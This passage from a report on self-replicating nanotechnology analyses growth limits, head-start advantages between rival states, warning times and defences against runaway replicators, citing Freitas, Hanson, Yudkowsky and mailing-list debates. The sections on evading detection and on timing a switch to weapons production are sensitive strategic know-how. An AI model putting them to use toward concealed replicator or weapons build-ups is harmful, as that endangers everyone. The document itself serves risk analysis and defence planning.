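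Freitas had earlier set a much stricter limit of about 10¹⁵ watts in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), roughly a fiftieth of what the 300 K case allows. At that power, ecophagy would take nearly four years. But he chose the limit to keep people's use of nanomachinery from seriously disturbing the climate. An industry would have reason to respect it because its owners need a livable climate, but it would not restrain machines that consume forests.

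The heat limit on nanofactories also depends on their energy source. Nuclear or fossil power adds heat that wouldn't otherwise have reached the surface. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, such power would have to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, to raise the average temperature to 300 K. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover, and over average ground the added heat is at most about 30% of the light they absorb.

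### How much depends on 100 megajoules per kilogram

Freitas's result hardly depends on the replication time. If each copy took 1,000 seconds instead of 100, the heat limit would take effect at ten times the mass, but linear growth would still last about 27 days after that. The replicators would avoid the limit only if they took more than 27 days to build their own mass.

The energy released per kilogram matters much more, because the time is directly proportional to it. The next table varies only this energy, with a replication time of 100 seconds, a temperature of 300 K and Freitas's climate model.

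| Energy per kilogram | Basis | Mass at which heat limits growth | Time from there to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's nearly reversible process | 5 × 10¹³ kg | 37 minutes |
| 48 MJ | *E. coli* on glucose, counting all the energy in its food | 1 × 10¹¹ kg | 13 days |
| 100 MJ | Drexler's estimate without special effort to save energy | 5 × 10¹⁰ kg | 27 days |
| 3,800 MJ | Assembler designed by Freitas and Merkle, lower estimate | 1.4 × 10⁹ kg | 2.8 years |
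| 15,000 MJ | The same assembler, upper estimate | 3.5 × 10⁸ kg | 11 years |

At 0.1 MJ per kilogram the heat limit practically disappears, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why replicators couldn't be that efficient, and there are fairly good reasons to doubt that they could. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine that wastes one bond's worth of energy on each carbon bond it makes uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom. That comes to 56 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Getting down to 0.1 MJ would mean recovering more than 99.8% of this energy at every step, and friction makes that harder as the machinery speeds up. A replicator that is this efficient and also copies itself in 100 seconds is much less believable than one that does only one of these. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* also reports Merkle's remark that essentially all the proposals of the time were quite wasteful of energy.

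The two highest figures in the table show how wasteful a first machine might be, and both exceed what biomass could supply. At 3,800 MJ per kilogram, all the energy in the biosphere would be enough for only about 2% of the target mass. Even at 100 MJ per kilogram, the replicators would run slightly short of energy, and Freitas accepted that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything.

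Greater efficiency would do much less for replicators that run on sunlight and air. Drexler's 0.1 MJ is the energy lost as heat, but a machine that makes diamond from carbon dioxide must also store about 33 MJ in each kilogram of diamond, however well it is designed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds similar minimums for most industrial materials, from a few to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Perfect efficiency would therefore cut the doubling time of a one-kilogram layer only from 19 days to about six, whereas it speeds up heat-limited growth a thousandfold.

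### Room to spread

Replicators in the middle of a colony eventually have nowhere to put new copies. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis of identical factories that sit side by side on the Moon and get their raw material from the soil beneath them. A square factory has room for only four neighbours that share a side. Once those places are full, it can't add another copy, so only the factories at the edge of the colony still replicate. In one such layout there are 2n² − 6n + 8 factories after n replication times. After four replication times there are 16 factories, the same number as doubling would give, but after 20 there are only 688 instead of about a million.

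Growth becomes quadratic when a colony's edge advances at a steady speed, because its radius is then proportional to time and its area to time squared. In three dimensions, as with probes spreading through space, growth becomes cubic.

This limit affects fast replicators much sooner than slow ones. To grow exponentially, a circular colony of radius r has to expand its edge at a speed of r/(2τ), where τ is the replication time, so the required speed increases as the colony grows. Wind carries microscopic machines at about 10 metres per second. If replication takes 100 seconds, the colony has to expand faster than the wind once its radius passes two kilometres. At that size it weighs around 100,000 tonnes, if the replicators turn everything they reach into about eight kilograms of machinery per square metre. If replication takes a day, wind speed doesn't become the limit until the radius reaches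 about 1,700 kilometres, so most of the growth is over before dispersal matters.

Starting in many places delays the limit, because each colony has less ground to cover before it meets its neighbours. Freitas calculates the minimum time to cover the Earth at 10 metres per second as follows.

| Evenly spaced starting sites | Distance between neighbouring sites | Minimum time to cover the Earth |
|---|---|---|
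| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |

The time to consume the biosphere falls with the square root of the number of sites, so a hundred times as many sites cut it to a tenth. The mass at each site hardly matters. A million of Freitas's smallest replicators weigh about two billionths of a gram in total. If they started 20 kilometres apart and nothing else limited them, they could consume the biosphere in under two hours. A thousand tonnes of the same machines in one heap would still need about a month. Anyone making a claim about the initial stock therefore has to give its location as well as its mass.

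Starting at more sites saves time only up to a point. With a replication time of 100 seconds, going beyond about 100,000 sites saves little, because growth at each site then takes as long as the spread between sites. With a doubling time of a day, a single site is nearly as good as a million, because growth from one machine takes 109 days and spreading by wind takes only 30.

Waste heat can also remove most of the advantage of starting at many sites. In Freitas's climate model, if the replicators keep the Earth below 300 K, the heat limit alone makes the job last 27 days, close to the time the wind needs to carry them everywhere from one place. A million starting sites would then save roughly a week. They would save most of a month only if the replicators were far more efficient than Freitas expected, or if the replicators let the planet heat up to near the boiling point of water. The total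 must also include the time needed to deliver machines to all those sites beforehand.

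## Deciding how much is enough and what a head start is worth

People who wanted power might aim to produce more than the rest of the world's industry, or to make a small amount of something that settles a conflict. Few would need to convert the biosphere. The table shows how long each aim would take a group that starts with one kilogram of replicators, if nothing slows the replication.

| Aim | Doubling every 1,000 seconds | Doubling every day | Doubling every year |
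|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the biosphere (1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg) | 14 hours | 50 days | 50 years |
| Match the world's steel output by weight | 7 hours | 32 days | 41 years |
| Make 1,000 tonnes of products | 6 hours | 21 days | 21 years |
| Make one tonne of products | 3 hours | 11 days | 11 years |

The last two rows include the extra doubling time that building the products takes.

Matching an industry means matching its rate of production, so the mass of replicators required depends on how fast they work. The world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. Replicators that take a year to make their own mass would need a stock of two billion tonnes to match that. If they took a day, they would need about 5.5 million tonnes, and if they took 1,000 seconds, they would need about 63,000 tonnes. Faster replicators need fewer doublings to reach the required stock, and each doubling takes less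 time. In all three cases, making the output at 100 MJ per kilogram would take about six terawatts, nearly a third of the world's present energy use. A group that relied on outside power could hardly reach that level without its suppliers' help.

A thousand tonnes might be enough against an opponent who can't hit back. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), pointed out that although killing is easy, it is hard to kill a large, well-armed enemy without suffering for it. An attacker facing a nuclear power would also want interceptors, and shelters for its own people. If the shelters took a tonne of manufactured material per person, a country of 300 million would need 300 million tonnes. Growing from a thousand tonnes to that amount would take 18 more doublings, almost half the total growth time.

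Even destroying the biosphere might not require converting all of it. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a mailing-list reply to Freitas, suggested that replicators could turn a tenth of the biomass into copies and cut up and store the rest. He thought this would spread destruction about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit allowed. The gain is smaller if only the mass of new replicators counts towards the heat, as in the corrected figures above. A tenth of the biomass is 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, a little under half of Freitas's target, so the heat-limited time falls from 27 days to 11.

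McCluskey made a stronger, more general argument that the heat limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things. If each kilogram of replicators could disable 100 kilograms of biomass, the target would fall to 5 × 10¹³ kilograms and the heat-limited time to about a day, though replicators released at one site would still need a month to spread on the wind. A smaller target saves far more time once growth is linear than during unchecked exponential growth, when the same reduction would save less than eight minutes at a doubling time of 100 seconds.

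### When to stop copying

A machine making a weapon or a solar panel isn't making another machine, so capacity used for products doesn't compound. Hall's rule for finishing a fixed job soonest is to switch from replication to production when the replicators reach 0.69 times the size of the job. There is a corresponding rule for a group that wants to make as much as possible by a fixed deadline.

Suppose a group has one kilogram of replicators and 20 days. Each day, every machine can make either a copy of itself or its own mass in products.

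| Days spent copying | Days spent producing | Products on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 kg |
| 10 | 10 | 10 tonnes |
| 15 | 5 | 164 tonnes |
| 16 | 4 | 262 tonnes |
| 18 | 2 | 524 tonnes |
| 19 | 1 | 524 tonnes |

Splitting the capacity evenly between copies and products every day would yield only 3.3 tonnes, because the stock would grow by half each day instead of doubling.

In general, if the deadline is D, the doubling time is T and the group switches at time s, then

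output = M₀ × 2^(s/T) × (D − s)/T

This is largest when D − s = T/ln 2, which means switching 1.44 doubling times before the deadline. Hall's rule gives the same switching time. In his example, the replicators spent their last 42 hours, or one and a half doubling times, on the product.

The best plan is risky if the group doesn't know the deadline. If war breaks out on day 18, a group that planned to switch to making weapons that day has 262 tonnes of replicators and no weapons. Had it switched on day 16, it would have 131 tonnes of weapons. If the war came on day 20 instead, switching early would have halved its output, the same loss as starting a day late. A cautious group might reasonably accept that. A group whose growth has already become linear should switch at once, because extra machines add nothing when sunlight or waste heat limits total output.

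A group could also assign machines to production one by one. Freitas and Merkle describe two analyses from 1980 in which each replicator makes a fixed number of copies, and production starts after a fixed number of generations. Limiting the copies slows growth surprisingly little, because most machines in a fast-growing stock are young and few have reached the limit. The stock doubles every 1.44 replication times if each machine stops after two copies, and every 1.03 replication times if each stops after five.

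### The value of a lead

Suppose two groups have identical replicators and the same initial stock, but one starts earlier by a lead L. At time t the leader has M₀ × 2^(t/T) and the follower has M₀ × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's advantage = 2^(L/T)

The advantage depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

| Doubling time | One day's lead | One week's lead | One year's lead |
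|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 10²⁶ | beyond the limits to growth | beyond the limits to growth |
| 10 hours | 5.3 | 114,000 | beyond the limits to growth |
| 1 day | 2 | 128 | beyond the limits to growth |
| 1 week | 1.1 | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 year | 1.002 | 1.01 | 2 |

At 1,000 seconds per doubling, a single machine needs 109 doublings to reach the mass of a converted biosphere. A week allows 605, so a leader with a week's head start would have stopped growing days before the follower began. A day's lead would give it about 170,000 tonnes of replicators by the time its rival finished one machine. At one doubling a year, a week's lead would give it about 1% more stock than its rival, which is probably less than either side's error in estimating the other's stock.

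The formula assumes equal starting stocks, so it can mislead badly when they differ. Suppose the leader starts with one kilogram that doubles daily, while a rival already has a tonne of machinery that lacks one essential part. When the rival gets the part a week later, the leader has 128 kilograms and the rival has nearly eight times as much. A large stock of almost complete replicators can therefore matter more than a head start.

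Equal doubling times are also an assumption. If the leader's stock doubles every T₁ and the follower's every T₂, which is shorter, then with equal initial stocks the follower draws level at

t = L × T₁/(T₁ − T₂)

If the leader starts a week early and its machines double every day, it stays ahead for 70 days after it starts if the follower's doubling time is 10% shorter, but for only 14 days if it is 50% shorter. A leader that needs a thousand tonnes of products within 21 days would beat the slower of these two followers but might well lose to the faster one.

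Finally, the advantage shrinks once the leader reaches a limit. If each side has its own territory and the same maximum stock, a follower with the same doubling time reaches that maximum exactly L after the leader does. The leader can use its advantage only until then, however large it was. But a leader that could seize its rival's resources, or claim the oceans and space first, might stay ahead permanently.

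### Why a week might decide everything, and why it might not

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating nanotechnology, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Citing Freitas, he wrote that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, so even a very close race might have a single winner. To spread that fast, the replicators would have to start from many sites.

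His deeper reason concerned supply chains. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and it can't improve either by itself. A molecular factory that could build solar cells and use common materials might supply its own energy and parts. Its owners could then keep every improvement and compound their gains separately from the world economy. In this report's terms, a lead is most valuable to a group with high closure.

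Yudkowsky then gave the opposing case. A leader with replicators would still have to design and debug weapons to defeat its rivals and a way to govern them afterward. A week might be far too short for that unless others had already published working designs.

Rivals would also have most of the technology. Because self-replication comes by degrees, a country whose machines could replicate using only what they found in the environment would probably face others whose machines copied themselves from prepared feedstock, and others that built similar machines on assembly lines. All of them might have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that no state would ever gain a sudden advantage, but he warned that this reassuring scenario also depended on many details, any of which could be wrong.

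The value of a head start depends largely on which step comes last. If weapons take six months to debug and replicators double daily, both sides' stocks will have stopped growing long before the weapons are ready. A week's lead in replicators would then be worth nothing, but a week's lead in finishing the weapons could matter enormously, because the side that finished first could use its idle replicators to build a huge arsenal within a day or so.

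Yudkowsky saw this danger too. In his example, a defence chief learns of a 50% improvement in batteries five minutes before a rival's weapons all incorporate it. Today the rival would first have to build a factory, which would give everyone else time to catch up.

Debugging protects rivals only while it is slow, so faster design would also weaken the reassuring half of his argument. He considered emulations of human researchers running on computers at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about a year's work in 50 minutes. If they could also make themselves faster, a small lead in design might compound as a lead in replicators does, though he didn't expect events to follow this course.

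### A standoff between equals

Gubrud thought a decisive lead unlikely and worried more about countries that were nearly evenly matched. He suggested that replicators might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes and that a military build-up might reach the limits of a country's resources in a day. Each generation a country missed would then put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. Since an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike, Gubrud argued that neither side could risk letting the other start building first.

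Nuclear deterrence has been more stable partly because a country with half as many warheads as its enemy can still destroy the enemy's cities. Two forces don't have this safety margin if each can destroy the other before it is used.

The strength of this argument depends on the doubling time. If a four-to-one imbalance is dangerous, a country can safely delay for less than two doublings. That is half an hour at Gubrud's speed, two days if stocks double daily, and two years if they double yearly. Governments can negotiate and inspect within two years, but not within half an hour.

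Reaching the limits to growth wouldn't necessarily end the danger. Gubrud expected opposing forces to mingle in the oceans and in orbit, which no country owns. The more machines each side added, the closer the nearest enemies would be and the less time a surprise attack would take. A side that struck everywhere at once could do great damage before the other's warnings reached all its forces. This second source of instability doesn't depend on fast replication, although fast replication would bring it sooner.

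Real rivals would also differ in technology and resources. A weaker country might start building early and in secret, then feel it had to attack before it lost its advantage. A stronger country might see a rival catching up and attack first.

Gubrud gave several reasons why nobody was likely to get far enough ahead to avoid such a standoff:

- Research was already spread across many countries.
- Being early would be very expensive, so a country that spent heavily might gain only a few years, while poorer countries followed at much lower cost.
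- Nuclear powers that fell behind could expand and hide their arsenals. He estimated that a country with the resources of the United States could make hundreds of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology.
- Elected leaders might refuse to attack a large country that hadn't provoked them, even if they expected to win.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting that one country would take over, but they give little reason to worry less about war. Leaders who fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead have a reason to race, even if they aren't convinced it will.

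Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought such fears could create the conflict they predicted. In *Total Tech Wars*, his 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that people can describe any important technology as a battle for total victory, that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, and that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first. Anyone who thinks nanotechnology is different therefore has to explain why, and a doubling time of minutes would be a good reason if someone could show it was achievable.

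### Pulling away from the world economy

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) had already questioned whether a small group could grow independently at all. He argued that futurists consistently expect too much self-sufficiency. People are rich because they specialise and trade across the world, and isolated regions have grown more slowly. A group that cut itself off would have to replace everyone else's work as well as do its own.

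By his figures, manufacturing made up about 15% of economic output at the time, and the equipment for it about 5%. Nanotechnology would directly make only the equipment cheap, so even free equipment would save only about 5% of output. To make all manufacturing cheap, nanofactories would also have to handle quality control, waste and repairs without people, which in 1999 required far better AI than anyone had. Automation has advanced a great deal since then, so this part of his case is weaker now. The argument about specialisation still applies to any group that depends on others for minerals, power or ideas.

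Cheap nanofactories would not necessarily encourage self-sufficiency either. According to the summary of a later Hanson post in *Whither Manufacturing?*, there is no general reason to expect nanotechnology to make production more local. Where goods are made depends on whether it is cheaper to make them centrally or close to their users. However, a government preparing for war might accept much higher costs for independence.

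In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a review of Drexler's 2013 book, Hanson distinguished how fast a finished technology works from how fast it arrives. Jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, he wrote, but this didn't let the first industrial nation take over the world. Industry had developed gradually, and other nations had it too by the time jets appeared. Drexler had observed that competitors often reach a technological threshold years apart, and feared that rapid scaling-up would turn such gaps into large military imbalances.

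Drexler's fear follows from the head-start formula if there is a threshold after which one side grows fast and the other can't. Hanson doubted that such a threshold exists. If replicators improve in small steps, the leader's doubling time might fall from 2 years to 1 while its rivals' falls from 2.5 years to 1.25, and there would be no single date when the lead began.

Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, nevertheless accepted that self-reproduction could give the first power to achieve it a large and sudden advantage. Its size would depend on how expensive production was just before replicators arrived. If cheap general-purpose factories already stood idle in most homes, as personal computers often do, replicators would add little. Its suddenness would depend on the reproduction time, the length of the lead and whether useful product designs were available. Yudkowsky identified much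 the same conditions, so the two disagreed mainly about how likely those conditions were to occur together.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same question for whole economies transformed by AI. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. A lead widens only if an economy's growth rate rises as it gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, a country that starts twice as large as its rival is 11 times as large by the time the leader has grown tenfold.

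Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting off trade. It thinks AI might raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution.

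Copying is a harder obstacle. Followers can buy a product and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or steal the plans. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Self-replicating products would make copying even harder to prevent, since a rival that obtained one working replicator could use it to make more.

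A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know enough to leak them. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong trade embargo.

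The doubling time determines whether a head start of months would be enough. A nation with 1% of the world's productive capacity needs between six and seven doublings to match the other 99%, even if everyone else stands still. With nanofactories that doubled daily, it could do this in a week. With robot factories that doubled yearly, it would need more than six years, and it would succeed only if the rest of the world neither copied its technology nor cut off its supplies in that time.

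## Comparing the warning time with the time people need to respond

How much warning people get depends on how much growing the stock still has to do when they notice it. If it keeps doubling every T hours,

warning time = T × log₂(target mass ÷ detection mass)

The warning time comes from the growth formula, with the detection mass in place of the initial stock. Suppose a monitoring system detects replicators once they weigh a tonne, and the aim requires a million tonnes. The remaining 20 doublings take five and a half hours if the stock doubles every 1,000 seconds, 20 days if it doubles daily, and 20 years if it doubles yearly. With 20 years of warning, governments could argue, change their minds and still act. With 20 days, they could carry out existing plans. Five and a half hours might pass before some of the people who would have to decide were even awake.

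The response time includes confirming the alarm, deciding what to do, moving equipment and waiting for it to work. People have enough time only if they notice the stock before it exceeds the target mass divided by 2^(response time/T). For a target of a million tonnes, the largest stock that still leaves enough time is as follows.

| Response time | Doubling every 1,000 seconds | Doubling every day | Doubling every year |
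|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82,000 tonnes | 970,000 tonnes | almost 1 million tonnes |
| 1 day | 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 500,000 tonnes | 998,000 tonnes |
| 1 week | less than one machine | 7,800 tonnes | 987,000 tonnes |
| 30 days | less than one machine | 0.9 kg | 945,000 tonnes |
| 1 year | less than one machine | less than one machine | 500,000 tonnes |

The 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms in the second row is the mass of about six of Freitas's smallest replicators. If replicators double every 1,000 seconds and people need a day to stop them, people would have to detect the first handful of machines, wherever on Earth they were.

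Making a detector a thousand times more sensitive adds only ten doublings to the warning, which is ten days if the stock doubles daily but less than three hours if it doubles every 1,000 seconds. The formula assumes that growth stays exponential until the stock reaches the target. If heat or sunlight slows the replicators before then, people have more time to respond, and most of the long warnings in the literature come from that slower stage.

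### Hidden stocks and open ones

The warning time doesn't depend on the initial stock, as long as that stock is below the detection mass. A larger stock only makes the alarm come sooner. With daily doubling and a detection mass of one tonne, a stock that starts as one of Freitas's machines sets off the alarm after 69 days, and one that starts as a gram sets it off after 20. In both cases, the stock reaches a million tonnes 20 days after the alarm. Someone who secretly builds a larger starting stock therefore reaches that mass sooner, but shortens the warning only if the starting stock is already large enough to detect.

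Suppose instead that a company openly runs 250,000 tonnes of nanofactories that make building materials. No detector raises an alarm, because the machines are supposed to be there. If the company, or somebody who has taken control of its machines, wants a million tonnes, the stock has to double only twice instead of 20 times. A stock that is already a million tonnes needs no growth, and could make its own weight in weapons in about one replication time.

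People would then have to detect a change of purpose, which is harder to measure than mass. Inspectors might notice unusual orders for feedstock or products that don't reach customers. The warning time would start when they understood what they were seeing, however long the factories had been visible. Even robot factories that double only once a year would be just a year from the target mass if they had already reached half of it for peaceful reasons.

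### What Freitas expected people to notice

Freitas's paper on ecophagy gives detection estimates for several kinds of free-living replicator, including one that lives on the sea floor and feeds on methane there. Freitas judged that instruments available in 2000 could detect a temperature change of 1°C over the bottom 100 metres of water. He calculated that conduction through the water would then carry 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 trillion watts over the world's sea floor. Replicators that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds using 100 MJ per kilogram give off 100 kilowatts per kilogram, so about 20 million kilograms of them would produce that much heat.

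At that point they would have consumed less than a billionth of the carbon available in the oceans, but they would need only 29 more doublings to grow from 20 million kilograms to 10¹⁶ kilograms, Freitas's lower figure for the carbon in undersea methane. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that would take about eight hours.

Slower replicators are harder to detect because each kilogram gives off less heat, but they leave far more time to respond. If they took a day to copy themselves, their mass at detection would be 86 times larger, but the remaining 22 or so doublings would take about three weeks.

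The sea-floor figure is probably optimistic. Currents and turbulence typically carry heat through deep water at least a hundred times faster than conduction does, so the replicators would have to give off correspondingly more heat to produce the same temperature difference. A hundredfold increase takes nearly seven doublings, which would use up almost two of the eight hours. Somebody would also have to be measuring the temperature in enough places near the sea floor to notice the difference.

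Freitas assumed that people would notice airborne solar-powered replicators when sunlight dimmed by 1%. A population that started from one machine would reach that point after 1.85 days and the shading limit described earlier, which he called full opacity, after 2.0 days. That would leave people about three and a half hours to respond. The term "full opacity" is slightly misleading, because randomly scattered machines would overlap and let roughly a third of direct sunlight through.

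Freitas mentions that dust monitors in chip factories can count as few as ten particles per cubic metre. He thought more discriminating versions might detect the replicators when their total mass was less than a hundred-millionth of what it would be at full opacity. That is a millionth of the mass that causes the 1% dimming, but detecting them at that point lengthens the warning only from three and a half hours to about 14.

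Freitas's twenty months for ecophagy that adds only 4°C (about four and a half months with the energy total corrected) is the duration of the whole process, though readers often take it as a warning time. Replicators that kept the warming just below 4°C wouldn't set off a thermal alarm, so people would have to notice something else, such as disappearing forests.

### From noticeable to fatal in five doublings

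Within weeks of the paper's publication, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney made this point in a message to an online mailing list, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000). He called the twenty-month scenario absurd because it assumed that replicators would take over the biosphere without anyone noticing. He also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was a strange choice for machines meant to stay cool and hidden. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven-month scenario would shrink to about three weeks. With the corrected energy total, it would shrink from 27 days to under three days. More broadly, Finney objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as relatively easy.

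The next day Finney made a more serious objection, that the replicators could already be spread over the whole world, in perhaps billions of places, before they start to multiply. They then wouldn't need to travel, and no single place would have to become conspicuously hot. Finney used Freitas's equation to compare the heat output that would warm the Earth by a noticeable 4°C with the output that would bring it to the boiling point of water. The second was about 70 times the first, a difference of six or seven doublings, which would take about ten minutes at 100 seconds each. Everything in the biosphere would then be dead, although the replicators would still need weeks to finish consuming it.

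Finney rounded his figures, and the rounding matters because he subtracted two nearly equal numbers. Without rounding, Freitas's equation gives a ratio of about 38, or just over five doublings. The interval then falls to about nine minutes, which makes the objection slightly stronger.

The equation has a weakness that neither side raised. It gives the planet's eventual temperature, but air takes time to heat. By Freitas's figures, the energy in the whole biosphere would warm a well-mixed atmosphere by only about 20°C, so the world's air wouldn't reach boiling point in ten minutes or at all. Plants are easier to heat. If all the heat stayed in the vegetation and the machines feeding on it, the temperature rise would be proportional to the mass of replicators built. Going from 4°C of warming to boiling would then take 23 times the mass, or between four and five doublings. At 100 seconds per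 doubling, that is seven or eight minutes, so Finney's conclusion still holds for life on land. Some heat would escape, which would slow the process but also delay the alarm.

Robert Bradbury, a programmer who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper and prepared the online version, defended it in a series of replies. In the first, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000), he agreed that the twenty-month scenario made no sense as a story and said it was meant to define limits. He knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both fast and energy-efficient, which is a reasonable answer to the point about 10 MJ per kilogram.

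Bradbury objected that widely spread replicators couldn't grow evenly. Deserts, the Arctic and the open ocean have too little food, so the heat would be concentrated in the richest regions, where satellites could detect it. He also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to analyse air and water. Turning living matter into machinery would probably release gases such as nitrogen oxides, and a network that accounted for normal weather might detect them long before the planet had warmed by 4°C. Once people had located the replicators, they could contain them as firefighters contain a fire, by destroying whatever lay in their path, with nuclear weapons as a last resort.

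Finney replied that the richest regions could still contain many billions of hot spots. A defence might destroy a few hundred of them, but not billions. He added that better instruments would give only minutes, or perhaps an hour, of extra warning. The formula supports this estimate, since with a doubling time of 100 seconds, an instrument a million times more sensitive adds 33 minutes.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, doubted that satellites would detect the early growth. He pointed out that looking for hot spots only works if they are in view, if there are enough instruments to cover the whole surface, and if the replicators grow aggressively from the start (Leitl, 2000). He thought a designer would more likely have them spread quietly first. Defenders would then need sensors and stockpiles throughout the landscape, which would take a long time to develop and debug. Bradbury conceded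 that a precise defence might not be available. He assumed that defenders would have technology about as good as the attackers'. As a fallback, he proposed heating or bombing infected areas while people sheltered in bunkers.

Both men assumed a replication time of 100 seconds, and most of their disagreement disappears if that figure changes. If doubling took a day, about five days would pass between noticeable and fatal warming, and instruments a million times more sensitive would add 20 more days. Bradbury's network would then be well worth building. With 100-second doublings, the network could do little except trigger a defence that was already in place and needed no human decision. Bradbury's strongest point, which doesn't depend on the doubling time, is that somebody has to spread the replicators first. Finney thought this might take many months, and people might detect that effort even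 if they couldn't detect the machines.

### How large a defence has to be

Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. They could build in advance large numbers of defensive machines that needn't be able to replicate. These machines could be more efficient because they would only have to attack, while the replicators would have to feed, copy themselves and hide or fight. Finally, disabling a complicated machine usually takes less material, energy and time than building one.

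He also gave a condition for holding a growing population steady. A stock of replicators with mass B and replication time τ adds new machinery at a rate of B/τ. If a defensive machine needs a time t to find and disable one replicator of its own weight, a defending stock of mass G removes replicators at a rate of G/t. The population stops growing if

G ≥ B × t/τ

Freitas expected the time a defender needs to deal with one replicator (t) to be much shorter than the time a replicator needs to copy itself (τ) in most cases. If t is ten seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, the defence can contain a population a hundred times its own mass, so 1,000 tonnes of defensive machines could contain 100,000 tonnes of replicators.

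But the defence doesn't grow with the replicators. Once they exceed 100,000 tonnes, the thousand tonnes of defensive machines can no longer stop them. The defence must therefore be in action before the replicators reach the largest mass it can hold, which may be well before they reach their target. If people notice the replicators at one tonne and they double every 1,000 seconds, the defenders have about four and a half hours. A thousand times as many defensive machines would give them less than three more hours.

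The time t includes the search, which is hardest when replicators are rare. If finding and disabling each one takes a day, a thousand tonnes of defensive machines could keep only 12 tonnes of replicators from growing, and a stock noticed at one tonne would pass that limit in an hour. Eliminating the replicators takes a larger defence than the formula gives, because the formula covers only holding their population steady.

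To clean the air quickly, Freitas's plan would use a million sites around the world, each launching 88 kilograms of small flying machines. The machines would join up pieces of net and sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours, several times longer than the three-and-a-half-hour warning. Freitas argued that the sweep could still catch up, because the replicators stop multiplying exponentially once they shade one another.

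Finney objected that if the net missed any replicators, the defenders would have to start again. With a replication time of 2,750 seconds, a single survivor in newly cleared air could have more than 40 trillion descendants a day later. Freitas mentions a denser net that could sweep the atmosphere in about 15 minutes, during which survivors would multiply by only about 1.4. If this net removed most of the replicators on each pass, it would easily outpace their growth. But it would need 10,000 times as much mesh, or about 44 million tonnes instead of 4,400.

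His most ambitious proposal was to inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. This would take 10²¹ microscopic machines, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres and a power use of 10 gigawatts. Finney thought this defence would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that replicators could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built it. Bradbury compared it to the immune system, which polices the body's cells using modest resources. Yudkowsky, whose objections Bradbury's message reproduces, asked why, if the machines could detect replicators, the replicators wouldn't detect the machines and hide. He noted that people can't reliably protect even their own computers, where they control every byte.

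Freitas accepted some of this. He wrote that once replicators stopped multiplying and began to destroy things, preparation would be the only advantage that remained fully effective. He recommended continuously monitoring the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and setting up a long-term research programme on defences, both starting well before anyone could build a replicator.

Bradbury thought people could deploy defences within days or weeks if they had already built them, and compared being unprepared to practising medicine without a stockpile of antibiotics. He wrote that even twenty months wouldn't help if nobody took the threat seriously. His estimate gives a rough test of whether defences would be ready in time. If a stock has 20 doublings left when people notice it and deployment takes two weeks, the doubling time has to be at least 17 hours. Phoenix's nanofactory would fail this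 test because it would double its capacity every 9 to 11 hours.

### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

People have had to respond to things that grow exponentially, though never to a molecular replicator. The fastest was Slammer, a computer worm that began to spread on 25 January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, and Slammer infected at least that many. In practice the worm clogged the networks it was using and took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable computers.

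People reacted quickly to the Slammer worm by the standards of such events, and many network operators were blocking its traffic within an hour. The worm was very easy to block because it was simple to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. But an hour is about 420 of Slammer's early doubling times. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the first blocking began long after almost every vulnerable machine was infected. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

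Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, but at least 75,000 computers didn't have it. This supports Bradbury's point about antibiotics, though a stockpile also has to reach the places that need it.

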